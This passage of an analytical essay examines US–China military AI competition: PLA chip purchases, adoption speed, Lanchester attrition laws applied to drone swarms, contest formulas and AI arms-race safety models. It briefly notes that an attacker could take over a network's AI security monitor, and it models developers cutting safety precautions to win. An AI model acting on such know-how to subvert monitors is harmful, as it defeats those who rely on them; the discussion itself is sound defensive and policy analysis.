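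A tender also doesn't prove delivery. According to WireScreen's title, the PLA has been acquiring the chips, but The Wire China notes that the same records don't show whether the controlled chips reached the military. Reuters points out that Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before announcing the winner, so completed awards are better evidence than requests.

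Even a confirmed chip purchase may be weak evidence of weapons work. Northwestern Polytechnical bought the two H200s for its management school. AFP's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs* reports that the notice had disappeared from the university's website a month later, along with a notice for two more H200s for its cybersecurity school. Researchers who count only the notices still online will miss some purchases.

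Records that name Nvidia chips also leave out Huawei chips. Cheung and Lau found that 100 Trust, a company that builds mainly on Huawei's processors, had won defence contracts for AI hardware worth tens of millions of yuan. Reuters separately found military affiliates seeking and using Huawei chips, though it couldn't verify all the tenders. According to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, still concluded in November 2026 that Beijing was trying to evade export controls to support its military AI programme.

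### Is compute a military resource in itself?

People who think a compute advantage would be decisive argue that once models are good enough, whoever can run the most of them gets the most work done. Heim argues that, in the economy, a country with ten times the compute can employ ten times as many AI workers. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, applies the argument to the armed forces. He told DefenseScoop that the fear of running out of compute, which he called "high-octane fuel", keeps him awake. CNAS (2026) argues that any lead in models will be short-lived and that the lasting contest is over infrastructure. It says that defence demand for tokens already far exceeds even optimistic forecasts of government supply.

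The US has most of the world's AI compute, but its armed forces are short of computers cleared for secret work. The Pentagon can't send classified material to most of the millions of chips that Amazon and Google have. Generous and colleagues describe the same problem in American national security work, where a lack of suitable computers and slow procurement keep the most powerful models from being used for important tasks.

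The Pentagon has asked Congress for nearly $30 billion for fiscal year 2027 to replace scattered clusters with integrated AI infrastructure. That is about 4% of what the four largest American technology companies expect to spend in 2026, so the Pentagon can solve the problem fairly quickly if Congress provides the money. The Special Competitive Studies Project goes further and proposes a Strategic Compute Reserve. Maven's 45-fold surge is a good reason to have spare capacity, but it doesn't show that the reserve must be large by commercial standards. In July 2025, a report carried by The Republic of Agora (2025) was still urging Congress to commission an independent study of how much compute AI agents would need in a war.

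The opposing view is that fielding, data, doctrine and cheap weapons matter more than compute. Gupta and Reddie call the idea that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the compute used to build it a mirage. Their examples are convincing for drones and target recognition, but they are much weaker evidence about cyber operations or weapons research, where a larger search can find more.

Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that AI ideas spread too fast for anyone to keep to themselves, so the advantage goes to whoever first turns a new model into a working military system. He lists compute among the requirements, but he means compute that soldiers can access on a ship or at a forward base.

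The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, takes the argument furthest. It calls a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" in military terms because armed forces take years to absorb AI. That doesn't quite follow. If both sides take three years to adopt each new model, the side whose laboratories are six months ahead still fields each one six months earlier. Only a difference between the two delays changes the lead:

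Lead in the field = lead in the laboratory + rival's adoption time − own adoption time

If American laboratories had a six-month lead and the PLA took 24 months to adopt a new model, American forces would be six months behind if they took 36 months to adopt theirs, and 18 months ahead if they took 12. A difference of a year or two in adoption time is quite plausible, so it could easily matter more than any improvement the extra chips bring to the models.

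### How quickly are the two sides adopting AI?

No public source directly measures how long either side takes to adopt AI. The Pentagon wants to integrate commercial models within thirty days of their public release. Its AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 covers warfighting, intelligence and office work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*.

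A military still has work to do after it installs a model. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that the biggest obstacle is the gap between a prototype and a system people trust in operations. Closing that gap takes clean data, clear lines of authority, connections to older systems that were not designed for AI, and people who understand both software and warfare. The US Army trains such officers, but Dotterrer reports that they have worse promotion prospects than their peers because the programme conflicts with the normal career timetable. In December 2025 the Army created a separate career track for AI specialists.

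American forces also depend on companies that can set conditions on how their models are used. Anthropic was the first to put frontier models on classified networks and won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. It then refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI's contract allows access only through the cloud, so the armed forces can't build its models into weapons or field equipment. The Army is trying to develop AI that works when communications fail through Project ARIA, which was at an early stage in 2026.

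The PLA has fewer problems of this kind because it makes heavy use of openly released models. Anyone with the parameters can run them on a private server, adapt them to secret data and keep using them even if the developer objects. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. McFaul and Bresnick report that by March a military unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training range that could use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack". Other units have requested DeepSeek systems to command groups of unmanned vehicles, translate documents and support propaganda.

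Requesting delivery of a system within two months is much easier than relying on one in battle. Cheung and Lau counted dozens of DeepSeek tenders in six months on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. In October 2025 they still described adoption as nascent. Chinese military researchers have complained that the models respond at uneven speeds, that tests use small samples, and that some outputs assign targets too aggressively.

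*China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article by CSET researchers, argues that the PLA's rapid prototyping will help it learn even when individual projects fail. But the PLA lacks combat experience and much of the data that military models need, such as the electromagnetic signatures of foreign radars. The researchers also suspect that Chinese leaders want AI partly because they don't trust their own officers' judgment. Officers their leaders distrust may be poorly placed to notice when the software is wrong.

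## When can better weapons beat five times as many?

Better weapons can beat five times as many if each is somewhere between five and 25 times as effective as its opponent. Fivefold effectiveness is enough when the larger side can use only part of its force at a time. If all its units can fight from the start, the smaller side's weapons must be 25 times as effective. Both figures come from Lanchester's laws, which the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out in 1916. The laws matter here because the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, but China can probably make around 20 times as many drones a year as the US Army hopes to buy.

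### Two laws of attrition

Suppose two forces, A and B, shoot at each other, and every unit can see and aim at an enemy. Each side then loses units at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting:

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Here a is the number of B's units that one of A's units destroys per minute, and b is the reverse. Watkins, in *Lanchester's Theory of Warfare*, starts from the same pair of equations. Dividing one by the other gives aA dA = bB dB, and integrating both sides gives:

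aA² − bB² = constant

If the constant is zero, the two sides wipe each other out. So a side's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units, which is known as the square law. A force outnumbered five to one needs units 5² = 25 times as effective to draw.

In a battle of 500 units against 100 of equal quality, where each unit destroys one enemy every ten minutes, the larger side at first destroys 50 units a minute and loses ten. Its losses then fall because fewer enemies are left to shoot at it. After about two minutes, it has destroyed all 100 enemy units and has √(500² − 100²), or about 490, of its own left.

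The linear law describes forces that fire into an area without aiming at particular targets, as artillery often does. More soldiers in the area mean more hits, so each side's losses depend on both sides' numbers:

dA/dt = −bAB

dB/dt = −aAB

The same steps now give aA − bB = constant. If both sides' units were equally effective, 500 units fighting 100 would finish the battle with 400 left. Fivefold effectiveness would be enough for the smaller side to draw. A series of duels on a narrow front gives the same result, because soldiers waiting behind the front can't fight. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) accordingly assigns linear laws to ancient hand-to-hand combat and modern indirect fire, and the square law to direct fire.

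It isn't always obvious which law a battle follows. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) applies the square-law equations to the Somme and Verdun. But The Strategist's *Geek of the week* (2013) says that when massed armies meet along a wide front, losses depend on the sizes of both armies, which leads to the linear law.

The larger side can also lose its advantage if its units arrive in separate groups. Suppose the 100 units fight the 500 in five groups of 100, one after another. Each group has a strength of 100², so the total is 5 × 100² instead of 500². The smaller side can now draw with units five times as effective, even though every engagement follows the square law. Jamming, mountains or a shortage of launch sites could split a drone force in this way. Keeping the enemy divided may help a much smaller force more than a better weapon would.

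### Missile exchanges

Lanchester's equations assume a steady stream of losses, which suits gunfire better than missiles. For ships that fire missiles in salvoes, analysts often use equations from Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer:

Ships disabled = (accurate missiles fired at them − missiles they intercept) ÷ hits needed to disable a ship

Suppose ten ships face two, and each ship can fire four accurate missiles, intercept three and survive one hit but not two. The larger fleet fires 40 missiles. The two ships intercept six, and the other 34 get through, though four would be enough to destroy both ships. The smaller fleet fires eight missiles, and the larger fleet, which can intercept 30, stops them all.

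More firepower helps the smaller fleet very little until it reaches a threshold. If each of the two ships fired 15 missiles instead of four, the larger fleet could still stop them all. At 25 missiles each, 20 would get through and disable all ten ships. If both fleets fired at the same moment, the two ships would be lost as well, but if the two ships found the enemy and fired first, they would win without a loss. Better AI might help the smaller fleet find the enemy first, which in this example changes the result more than any modest improvement in the missiles.

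*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports a similar threshold in a simulation of two drone swarms. When the defenders' weapons fall below a critical range, the attacking swarm becomes as effective as one 10 to 100 times its size. The result applies only to that model's flight dynamics and weapons, but it suggests that a single figure for "effectiveness" can be misleading, because a small difference in range may decide some battles and have no effect on others.

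### The RAND study

The most relevant recent use of the square law is in RAND's January 2026 study of AI and future warfare, by Burdette and six colleagues. They asked how AI could change four basic competitions in warfare: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They call the result a preliminary assessment. It is a framework for thinking about a future war, not a simulation of one.

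The RAND team illustrates the trade-off between quantity and quality with an example from 1945, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. Germany's Me 262, the first jet fighter in combat, had roughly a nine-to-one advantage in lethality over the American P-51D Mustang. Under the square law, three times as many Mustangs would cancel that advantage, because 3² = 9. The team thinks nine to one is probably about as large an advantage as either side could get against a sophisticated rival.

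If the team is right about that limit, quality can't make up for a five-to-one disadvantage under the square law, because the weapons would have to be 25 times as good. Under the linear law, quality could easily make up for it. But the limit relies heavily on one aircraft, the Me 262, whose record isn't a clean test of jets against propellers. Germany was short of fuel and trained pilots, and Allied fighters often caught the jets as they took off or landed.

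ScienceBlog also describes a battle between 300 autonomous fighters and 950 cheaper drones. If each fighter is nine times as effective as a drone, the square law gives the fighters a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left. ScienceBlog says each fighter could kill nine enemies for every loss, but in this battle the fighters kill only about two drones for each fighter lost. The exchange rate would be nine to one if the numbers were equal. If the fighters killed nine drones for every loss whatever the numbers, the linear law would apply, and it would take 2,700 drones to stop them.

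Lower costs could make larger numbers more attractive. The study estimates that a J-20, a crewed Chinese stealth fighter, costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie would. At that ratio, 950 robotic fighters would cost as much as 202 J-20s. If both sides spent the same amount, each J-20 would have to be 22 times as effective as a robotic fighter to draw under the square law, and 4.7 times as effective under the linear law.

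In this comparison the cheap aircraft are American and the expensive ones Chinese. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, argue similarly that large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems could let the United States deter or defeat a major power with larger forces. CSIS's *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* attributes part of the saving to not needing life support, displays or an escape system for a pilot. The time it takes to replace planes is another reason to want such aircraft. CSIS warns that if the US Air Force needed far more planes during a war with China, it would probably wait well over two or three years for them.

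The RAND team doubts that AI will make the battlefield transparent. It expects armies to use AI to coordinate decoys, generate false radio traffic and time movements for gaps in satellite coverage. An opponent searching for those forces has to combine reports from many sensors into one picture. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. If each extra decoy doubled the number of possible pictures, five times the compute would let the searching side handle only two more decoys. That is a worst case, since approximate methods often work well. Still, decoys cost little, and more compute cannot recover information that the sensors never collected.

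The team expects commanders to keep setting objectives and leaving local units to decide how to reach them, because front-line units and headquarters each know things the other doesn't. Better reasoning at either level doesn't remove that difference, especially when the enemy is jamming communications.

### Chinese plans to win through quantity

On 17 March 2026 *PLA Daily*, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, published an article applying the square law to drone swarms. According to *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026), the article argues that cheap, mass-produced drones linked by intelligent systems can win through numbers. It also argues that the pursuit of peak performance has made weapons more expensive to develop, produce and maintain.

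The authors say China has to control costs, produce drones in bulk and keep supplying them to the front. Morale, command and training still matter, although drones don't get tired or frightened. People also have to set objectives and respond to surprises. McCauley thinks this reliance on human control could limit the benefit of autonomous weapons. He also thinks the argument could lead the PLA to put less emphasis on expensive ships, aircraft and artillery, but it comes from a newspaper article by theorists and doesn't establish what the PLA plans to buy.

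陳 and 徐, two Taiwanese officers, trace the PLA's work on drone swarms to an American concept of the late 1990s. Chinese theorists had good reason to adopt it, because China has the industry to carry it out. The Chinese company DJI dominates the market for hobby drones, whose technology is the basis for small military ones. The US armed forces avoid buying from China, so they pay far more for American drones, many of which still contain Chinese parts.

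China doesn't publish its output of military drones, so any production ratio is rough. Dan Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told Reuters in November 2025 that Ukraine and Russia each made about four million drones a year and that China could probably make more than twice as many. The US Army was then buying about 50,000 a year, and Driscoll wanted it to buy at least a million within two to three years.

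| Product | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2026 (H100-equivalents, Nvidia and Huawei) | 23 million | 0.88 million | 26 to 1 for the US |
| Drones a year, US Army purchases in 2025 | 50,000 | 8 million or more | 160 to 1 for China |
| Drones a year, US Army target | 330,000–500,000 | 8 million or more | 16–24 to 1 for China |

The drone rows exaggerate the gap because they compare purchases by one American service, the Army, with Driscoll's guess at the capacity of all Chinese industry. Driscoll was also arguing for a larger programme. Even if his figure for China were four times too high, China could still make four to six times as many drones as the Army aims to buy.

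Most of these drones are small and short-range. Taiwan is about 130 kilometres from the Chinese mainland at the nearest point, several times as far as a typical small attack drone can fly. In the western Pacific, the number of long-range drones and the number of ships available to carry short-range ones would matter more than the total number of drones. The production figures are therefore most useful for judging a long war, in which factories could switch to other models.

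In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, Davis (2025) expects production of cheap, accurate weapons to keep accelerating. He cites Jevons's paradox, in which people use more of something as it becomes cheaper to use, and the Red Queen effect, in which each side must keep improving just to hold its position.

### How much better would American drones have to be?

If China had 20 times as many drones, American drones would have to be 20 times as effective to match them under the linear law, and 400 times as effective under the square law.

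Replacing losses doesn't make this easier. If both sides start with nothing and add new drones at a steady rate, the square law applies to those rates, so a side that makes a twentieth as many still needs drones 400 times as effective. It could do better by destroying the enemy's factories, launch sites or supply routes, because the rates would then no longer be fixed.

Better targeting gives a large but limited gain. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes it as a force multiplier, with examples from the interception of aircraft in 1940 to the AI systems that keep Ukrainian drones locked on their targets. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit from 10–20% to 70–80%, an improvement of 3.5 to eight times. Under the linear law, this offsets a numerical disadvantage of the same size,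 but under the square law it offsets only 1.9 to 2.8 to one. Further gains are limited because a drone that already hits 80% of the time has little room to improve.

Several improvements together could do more. Suppose American drones hit four times as often as Chinese ones, choose targets worth twice as much and are twice as likely to get past defences. They would be 16 times as effective, enough to offset a numerical disadvantage of 16 to one under the linear law but only four to one under the square law. These gains would give an advantage only if China's drones lacked them. China seems unlikely to lack them for long, since guiding a small drone takes so little compute.

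A higher price also reduces the benefit of better weapons. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an August 2026 article from the US Army War College, recommends that the armed forces judge weapons by their cost per effect. A $500 drone that hits once in five attempts costs $2,500 per hit. A $5,000 drone that never misses costs twice as much per hit, so it is worth buying only if it reaches better targets or if something other than money, such as pilots or launchers, is scarce.

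Coordination may be a better use for advanced AI, because it affects whether a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers. Twenty thousand drones that arrive in small groups under separate pilots are much weaker than the square of their numbers would suggest. If software lets them find targets together and attack at once, they come much closer to that strength. China needs AI for this more than the United States does, since it has more drones to coordinate. The United States could respond by jamming the links between drones or spreading out its own forces.

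Neither country had mastered drone swarming by late 2026. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) says swarming is not yet fully mature, and the Carnegie Endowment finds that drones still need a lot of work from pilots. Until that changes, the number of trained pilots limits how many drones can fight at once, so an army with 20 times as many drones doesn't have 20 times the strength, let alone 400 times.

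### Do real battles follow the laws?

The best-known evidence for the square law comes from Iwo Jima in 1945. In 1954 the American analyst J. H. Engel fitted the law's equations to daily figures for US troop strength and got a close match. By his estimates, each Japanese defender was about five times as effective as an American attacker, which makes sense for soldiers in prepared tunnels and bunkers. Under the square law, that advantage would have let the Japanese hold out against 2.3 times their number. They lost because about 73,000 Americans landed against 21,500 Japanese, a ratio of 3.4 to one.

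This support is weaker than it seems. Engel had no daily figures for Japanese losses, so he could test only one of the two equations. He also chose the effectiveness values to fit the battle.

Later studies using data from both sides have given the square law less support. Ian Johnson and Niall MacKay studied daily losses in the Battle of Britain and found them closer to the linear law, although Lanchester intended the square law for this kind of fighting, air combat with aimed guns. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes tested several versions of Lanchester's laws on the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes. None of the basic laws fitted the data particularly well, and none was consistently better than the others.

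The equations can fit a battle much better if analysts let effectiveness change during the fighting. With that adjustment, a version for fights between bombers and fighters accurately predicted 90% of an engagement. But analysts rarely know in advance how effectiveness will change, so a good fit to a past battle doesn't necessarily help to predict a future one. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat, uses the phrase "base of sand" for the wider problem that combat models rest on very little empirical knowledge of how combat works.

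For a five-to-one disadvantage, the factors of five and 25 are best taken as reference points for different kinds of fighting. The factor for a real battle might fall between them, or outside them if surprise, morale or terrain dominates. The evidence does not justify treating 25 as a fixed rule, as people sometimes do when arguing that quantity must win.

Even an accurate forecast of losses may be little help in predicting which side will achieve its aims in a war. In the 39-day campaign against Iran in 2026, American forces carried out over 13,000 strikes, according to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026). They averaged about 330 strikes a day, while Iran launched about 170 missiles and drones a day. Iran nevertheless destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, and its government was still in place in June. The Carnegie Endowment says AI greatly increased the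 speed and scale of the American strikes without bringing strategic success.

### Are AI agents like soldiers?

The square law doesn't apply directly to compute, so a five-to-one advantage wouldn't make America 25 times as strong. In Lanchester's equations, numbers count twice because each extra unit destroys enemies and, by doing so, protects its own side. American AI chips don't destroy Chinese ones, and having five times as many usually means more work done or a somewhat better model.

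Cyber conflict looks like the best case for the analogy, because a chip can run copies of an AI agent that attack and defend computers. Some of it resembles a battle. For example, both sides' agents might run on machines inside the same network and try to seize the machines their enemies run on. Each machine a side loses would leave it with one fewer agent to fight back, and all the agents could choose their targets, so something like the square law could apply. Numbers also help directly in an attack that floods a website with traffic, because each machine adds to the total.

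Most cyber operations are different. A defender who blocks an agent doesn't destroy the chip it ran on, and the attacker can start another copy within seconds. But once defenders discover the flaw the agent relies on, they can fix it on thousands of machines, and the method stops working for every copy at once.

Making more attempts can raise the risk of revealing the method. If each attempt had a 1% chance of revealing it, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of doing so, and 500 attempts a 99% chance. The side with more compute might do better to use it to plan a few attempts carefully.

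Greater numbers help more in the search for software flaws, where the two sides race to find each one first. If each side finds flaws at random, at a rate proportional to its compute, a defender with five times the attacker's compute will find any given flaw first five times out of six. But the attacker may need only one flaw, and in software with 100, it would expect to find about 17 before the defender does. If the software has only three flaws, the defender has a 58% chance of finding all of them first.

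Burdette and colleagues see this as the main hope for defenders. According to ScienceBlog, they think AI could reverse the attacker's present advantage by helping programmers write code with far fewer flaws. Compute used this way would be most valuable years before a conflict, when the software was being written and replaced. The team also warns that defensive AI systems are themselves targets, and that an attacker who took over a network's AI security monitor could gain access to everything it protects.

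## What do models of an arms race say about the side with less?

In the simplest model of a contest, a side with a fifth of its rival's resources wins one time in six. Changing one number in the formula raises that to almost one in three or lowers it to one in 26, and nobody has measured that number for AI. In models of a race to build the first very powerful AI, a follower rarely wins by taking risks, but a close follower makes the race more dangerous. How long a lead lasts depends on whether AI speeds up the leader's research faster than the leader's methods spread.

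### A formula for contests

A defender with five times the attacker's compute finds a given software flaw first five times out of six. That is a special case of a contest success function, which turns two sides' efforts into each side's chance of winning:

p = x^m ÷ (x^m + y^m)

Here x is one side's effort, y is its rival's, and p is the first side's chance of winning. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces this family of formulas to Tullock (1980) and Skaperdas (1996).

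The odds of winning are (x/y)^m, where the exponent m measures how strongly the result depends on effort. At m = 0, effort makes no difference and each side has an even chance. At m = 1, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. As m gets very large, the side that makes more effort becomes almost certain to win. For a five-to-one ratio at m = 0.5, the odds are √5, or about 2.24, to one, which gives the side with more a 69% chance.

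| Ratio of effort | Stronger side's chance, m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 59% | 67% | 80% |
| 5 to 1 | 69% | 83% | 96% |
| 7 to 1 | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 16 to 1 | 80% | 94% | 99.6% |

At five to one, the weaker side's chance of winning falls from 31% to 4% as m rises from 0.5 to 2. Raising the ratio from five to 16 at m = 1 lowers it only from 17% to 6%. Uncertainty about m therefore matters more here than disagreement over how many chips China has.

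To estimate m, a researcher needs many finished contests with known efforts and clear winners. The AI race is a single, unfinished contest with no agreed finishing line. "Effort" could also mean compute, money or skilled people, and each would have its own m. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries racing to superintelligence. In its model, the outcome depends on chance unless everyone knows how much capability superintelligence takes.

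Epoch AI's index provides a little evidence on m for model capability, because every model at the top since 2023 has been American. If ten new models had taken the top spot, each in a separate five-to-one contest, the chance that all ten would be American is 16% at m = 1 and 68% at m = 2. This is only weak evidence for the higher value, because developers build on their last model and the contests aren't really separate.

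Modellers therefore have to choose a value. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a related formula in which a laboratory's odds of winning depend on how many months ahead it finishes. Gan assumes that three racing laboratories spend half their compute on research, then picks the sensitivity to the lead that would produce this split. At that value, a laboratory with a six-month lead over a single rival wins 61% of the time. If the modelled period is shorter than about 13 months, no value produces the split.

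The formula also leaves out the value of a win. At m = 1, a side with a fifth of its rival's resources has a 17% chance of winning if the first win ends the contest. If there are five independent rounds, it has a 60% chance of winning at least one.

### Racing to the precipice

A contest success function leaves out the possibility that the side with less will take fewer safety precautions. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of that choice. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

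A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and μ. Recklessness can make up for low capability when μ is small, but capability matters much more than recklessness when μ is large.

The risk depends on what the teams know. These figures apply the model's formulas to two teams:

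| Enmity (e) | Importance of ability (μ) | Disaster risk if teams know nobody's capability | If each knows only its own | If both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams don't know how strong they or their rivals are, which surprised Armstrong and his co-authors. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close. A team that knows neither its own strength nor its rival's is more cautious.

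Suppose both teams know they are a distance Δ apart. To win, the follower has to cut its safety below s − Δ, where s is now the leader's safety. Its expected value from winning is then at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The gamble stops being worthwhile when:

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

So the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least e. The leader always wins, and the follower affects only how much risk the leader takes.

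Suppose, for illustration, that abandoning every precaution would save a project a year and that America is six months ahead, so Δ is 0.5. At maximum enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. With a 12-month lead, or half the enmity, it can be completely safe. In this model, China gains nothing by narrowing the gap without closing it, and makes the outcome more dangerous for everyone, including itself.

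When each team in the model knows only its own capability, the weaker team gambles by choosing less safety, but it still loses. With two teams at maximum enmity, a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.1, and one with 0.8 chooses 0.4. Subtracting safety from capability gives scores of 0.1 and 0.4. The stronger team wins because it starts with more capability and also cuts corners on safety.

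### What the model leaves out

The model doesn't represent unequal resources, because it draws both teams' capabilities from the same range and so gives neither an expected advantage. Enmity can't exceed 1, which rules out a government that would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory. The teams choose once, and the higher score always wins. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest several refinements, including uncertain capabilities, different levels of enmity and a race that unfolds over time.

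Timing is the main objection from Fudenberg and Koh. In a one-shot model nobody can watch a rival and respond. In theirs, two rivals advance at the same speed until they choose to stop, and the risk of disaster rises as they go. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point. If the news arrives slowly enough, both may race on until disaster strikes. Knowing what a rival is doing can therefore make a race safer, the reverse of Armstrong's result. (It isn't always so. With a middling level of trust, slightly faster news can tempt each side to wait for the other to stop first.)

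The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns how capable a rival is and the other concerns what it is doing. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but have more reason to take risks when they learn that they are close. It also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of victory, which corresponds to a high m in the contest formula.

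The rivals' hostility also matters. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile won't use a risky technology before it catches up, but that this does not always hold for highly adversarial rivals.

A country can also use compute for safety, which Armstrong's model doesn't allow. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk in some markets and lowers it in others. A country with five times the compute could use some of it to test its models more thoroughly and still finish first.

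Few of these models address a fivefold gap directly. Fudenberg and Koh assume identical rivals, and so does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which treats AGI as a prize for a single winner. These two models are therefore more useful for explaining why equal rivals race than for predicting what happens to the weaker side.

There is little experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of volunteers choose repeatedly between safe development and faster, unsafe development, and concluded that fear of falling behind encouraged unsafe choices. But the experiment varied only the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%), so it wasn't designed to isolate the effect of being behind. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas in most of the models disasters are shared.

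### When AI speeds up AI research

In the arms race models so far, each side's capability is fixed or grows at a steady pace. But if AI systems do more of the work of improving AI, progress speeds up as those systems get better. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a school of thought which holds that, once this happens, any gap between the leader and its rivals could only grow. Whether the gap grows depends partly on how it is measured, since a lead that stays the same in months can still grow in capability.

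*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) provides a model of AI progress that can be applied to the side with less compute. Capability runs from 0, when AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses the top human experts in every field. With the same compute, research at level 1 goes ten times as fast as at level 0. Compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling the compute used for research doubles its pace. At full speed, going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months, but going from 0.5 to 1 takes only the last three.

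Now add a follower that takes exactly the same path six months later. Gan's equations give:

| Month | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The gap in capability grows twelvefold even though the lag stays the same, so the claim that China will be "only" six months behind is incomplete without a date.

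The lag stays at six months only if the follower always has as much compute as the leader had six months earlier. Compute doubles in that time, so the follower needs half as much as the leader has at any given date. If it has less than half, its compute is more than six months behind, and its lag in capability gradually grows to match. In the next table, the follower starts six months behind and can't copy anything.

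| Compute ratio | Months behind in compute | Lag when the leader reaches level 1 and the follower later does too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 6 | 6 months |
| 5 to 1 | 14 | 11.5 months |
| 7 to 1 | 17 | 14 months |
| 16 to 1 | 24 | 19.5 months |

A five-to-one disadvantage nearly doubles the lag. These numbers come from assumptions about the future, and Gan calls the calibration illustrative, but the rule doesn't depend on the exact figures. The leader pulls away when the follower's delay in compute is longer than its delay in capability, unless the follower can copy.

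### A thousand times the researchers

Compute also limits how much AI can speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project modelled a point at which AI increases the supply of research talent a thousandfold, with every AI worker as productive as the best human researchers. Progress in the model was only 25 times faster, because compute for experiments stayed the same.

Even so, at 25 times the old pace, six months would bring as much progress as twelve and a half years did before. A follower that got the same AI researchers six months later would have to make up all of that progress, and with fewer chips it could run fewer of those researchers.

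A Chinese advantage in talent could matter more than the group allows. The group argues that two to four times as many researchers would make little difference, because by the same estimate a thousand times as many would speed up research only 25 times. But if speed rises as a constant power of talent, the exponent is ln(25)/ln(1,000), or about 0.47. Doubling the talent would then speed up research 1.4 times, and quadrupling it 1.9 times. Under Gan's assumption, five times the compute is worth a factor of 2.2, so a fourfold advantage in talent would offset most of it.

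The group has better reasons for discounting talent. It doubts that China has a talent advantage at all, since America attracts researchers from around the world. It also notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff, which suggests that the company finds compute more valuable at the margin. The exponent may not be constant either. If chips are already the bottleneck, extra researchers could spend much of their time waiting to use them.

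### What six months are worth

One way to measure the value of a lag is by the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a person would need. Amadori and colleagues cite research by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which found that this length doubles about every seven months. They also say it rose from 30 seconds in March 2023 to 15 minutes in February 2025. That thirtyfold increase in 23 months means a doubling every 4.7 months, so recent progress seems to have been faster than the long-run trend.

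A lead of L months multiplies the length by 2^(L/d), where d is the doubling time. The last column shows the effect that much faster AI research would have.

| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times | 64 times |

If the leader's best model can finish a task that takes a person 100 hours, a model six months behind can finish a 55-hour task at the slow pace of progress and a 35-hour task at the fast pace.

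Whether that matters depends on the task. Suppose an important cyber operation takes a skilled person 50 hours. Both sides can do it at the slow pace, but only the leader can at the fast pace. The leader then has about two months before the follower catches up on that task, because going from 35 hours to 50 takes the follower half a doubling. A fixed lag therefore gives the leader a series of short advantages, each on longer tasks than the last, and a military that takes a year to adopt a new model will miss most of them unless its rival is just as slow.

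### Do leads spread and fade?

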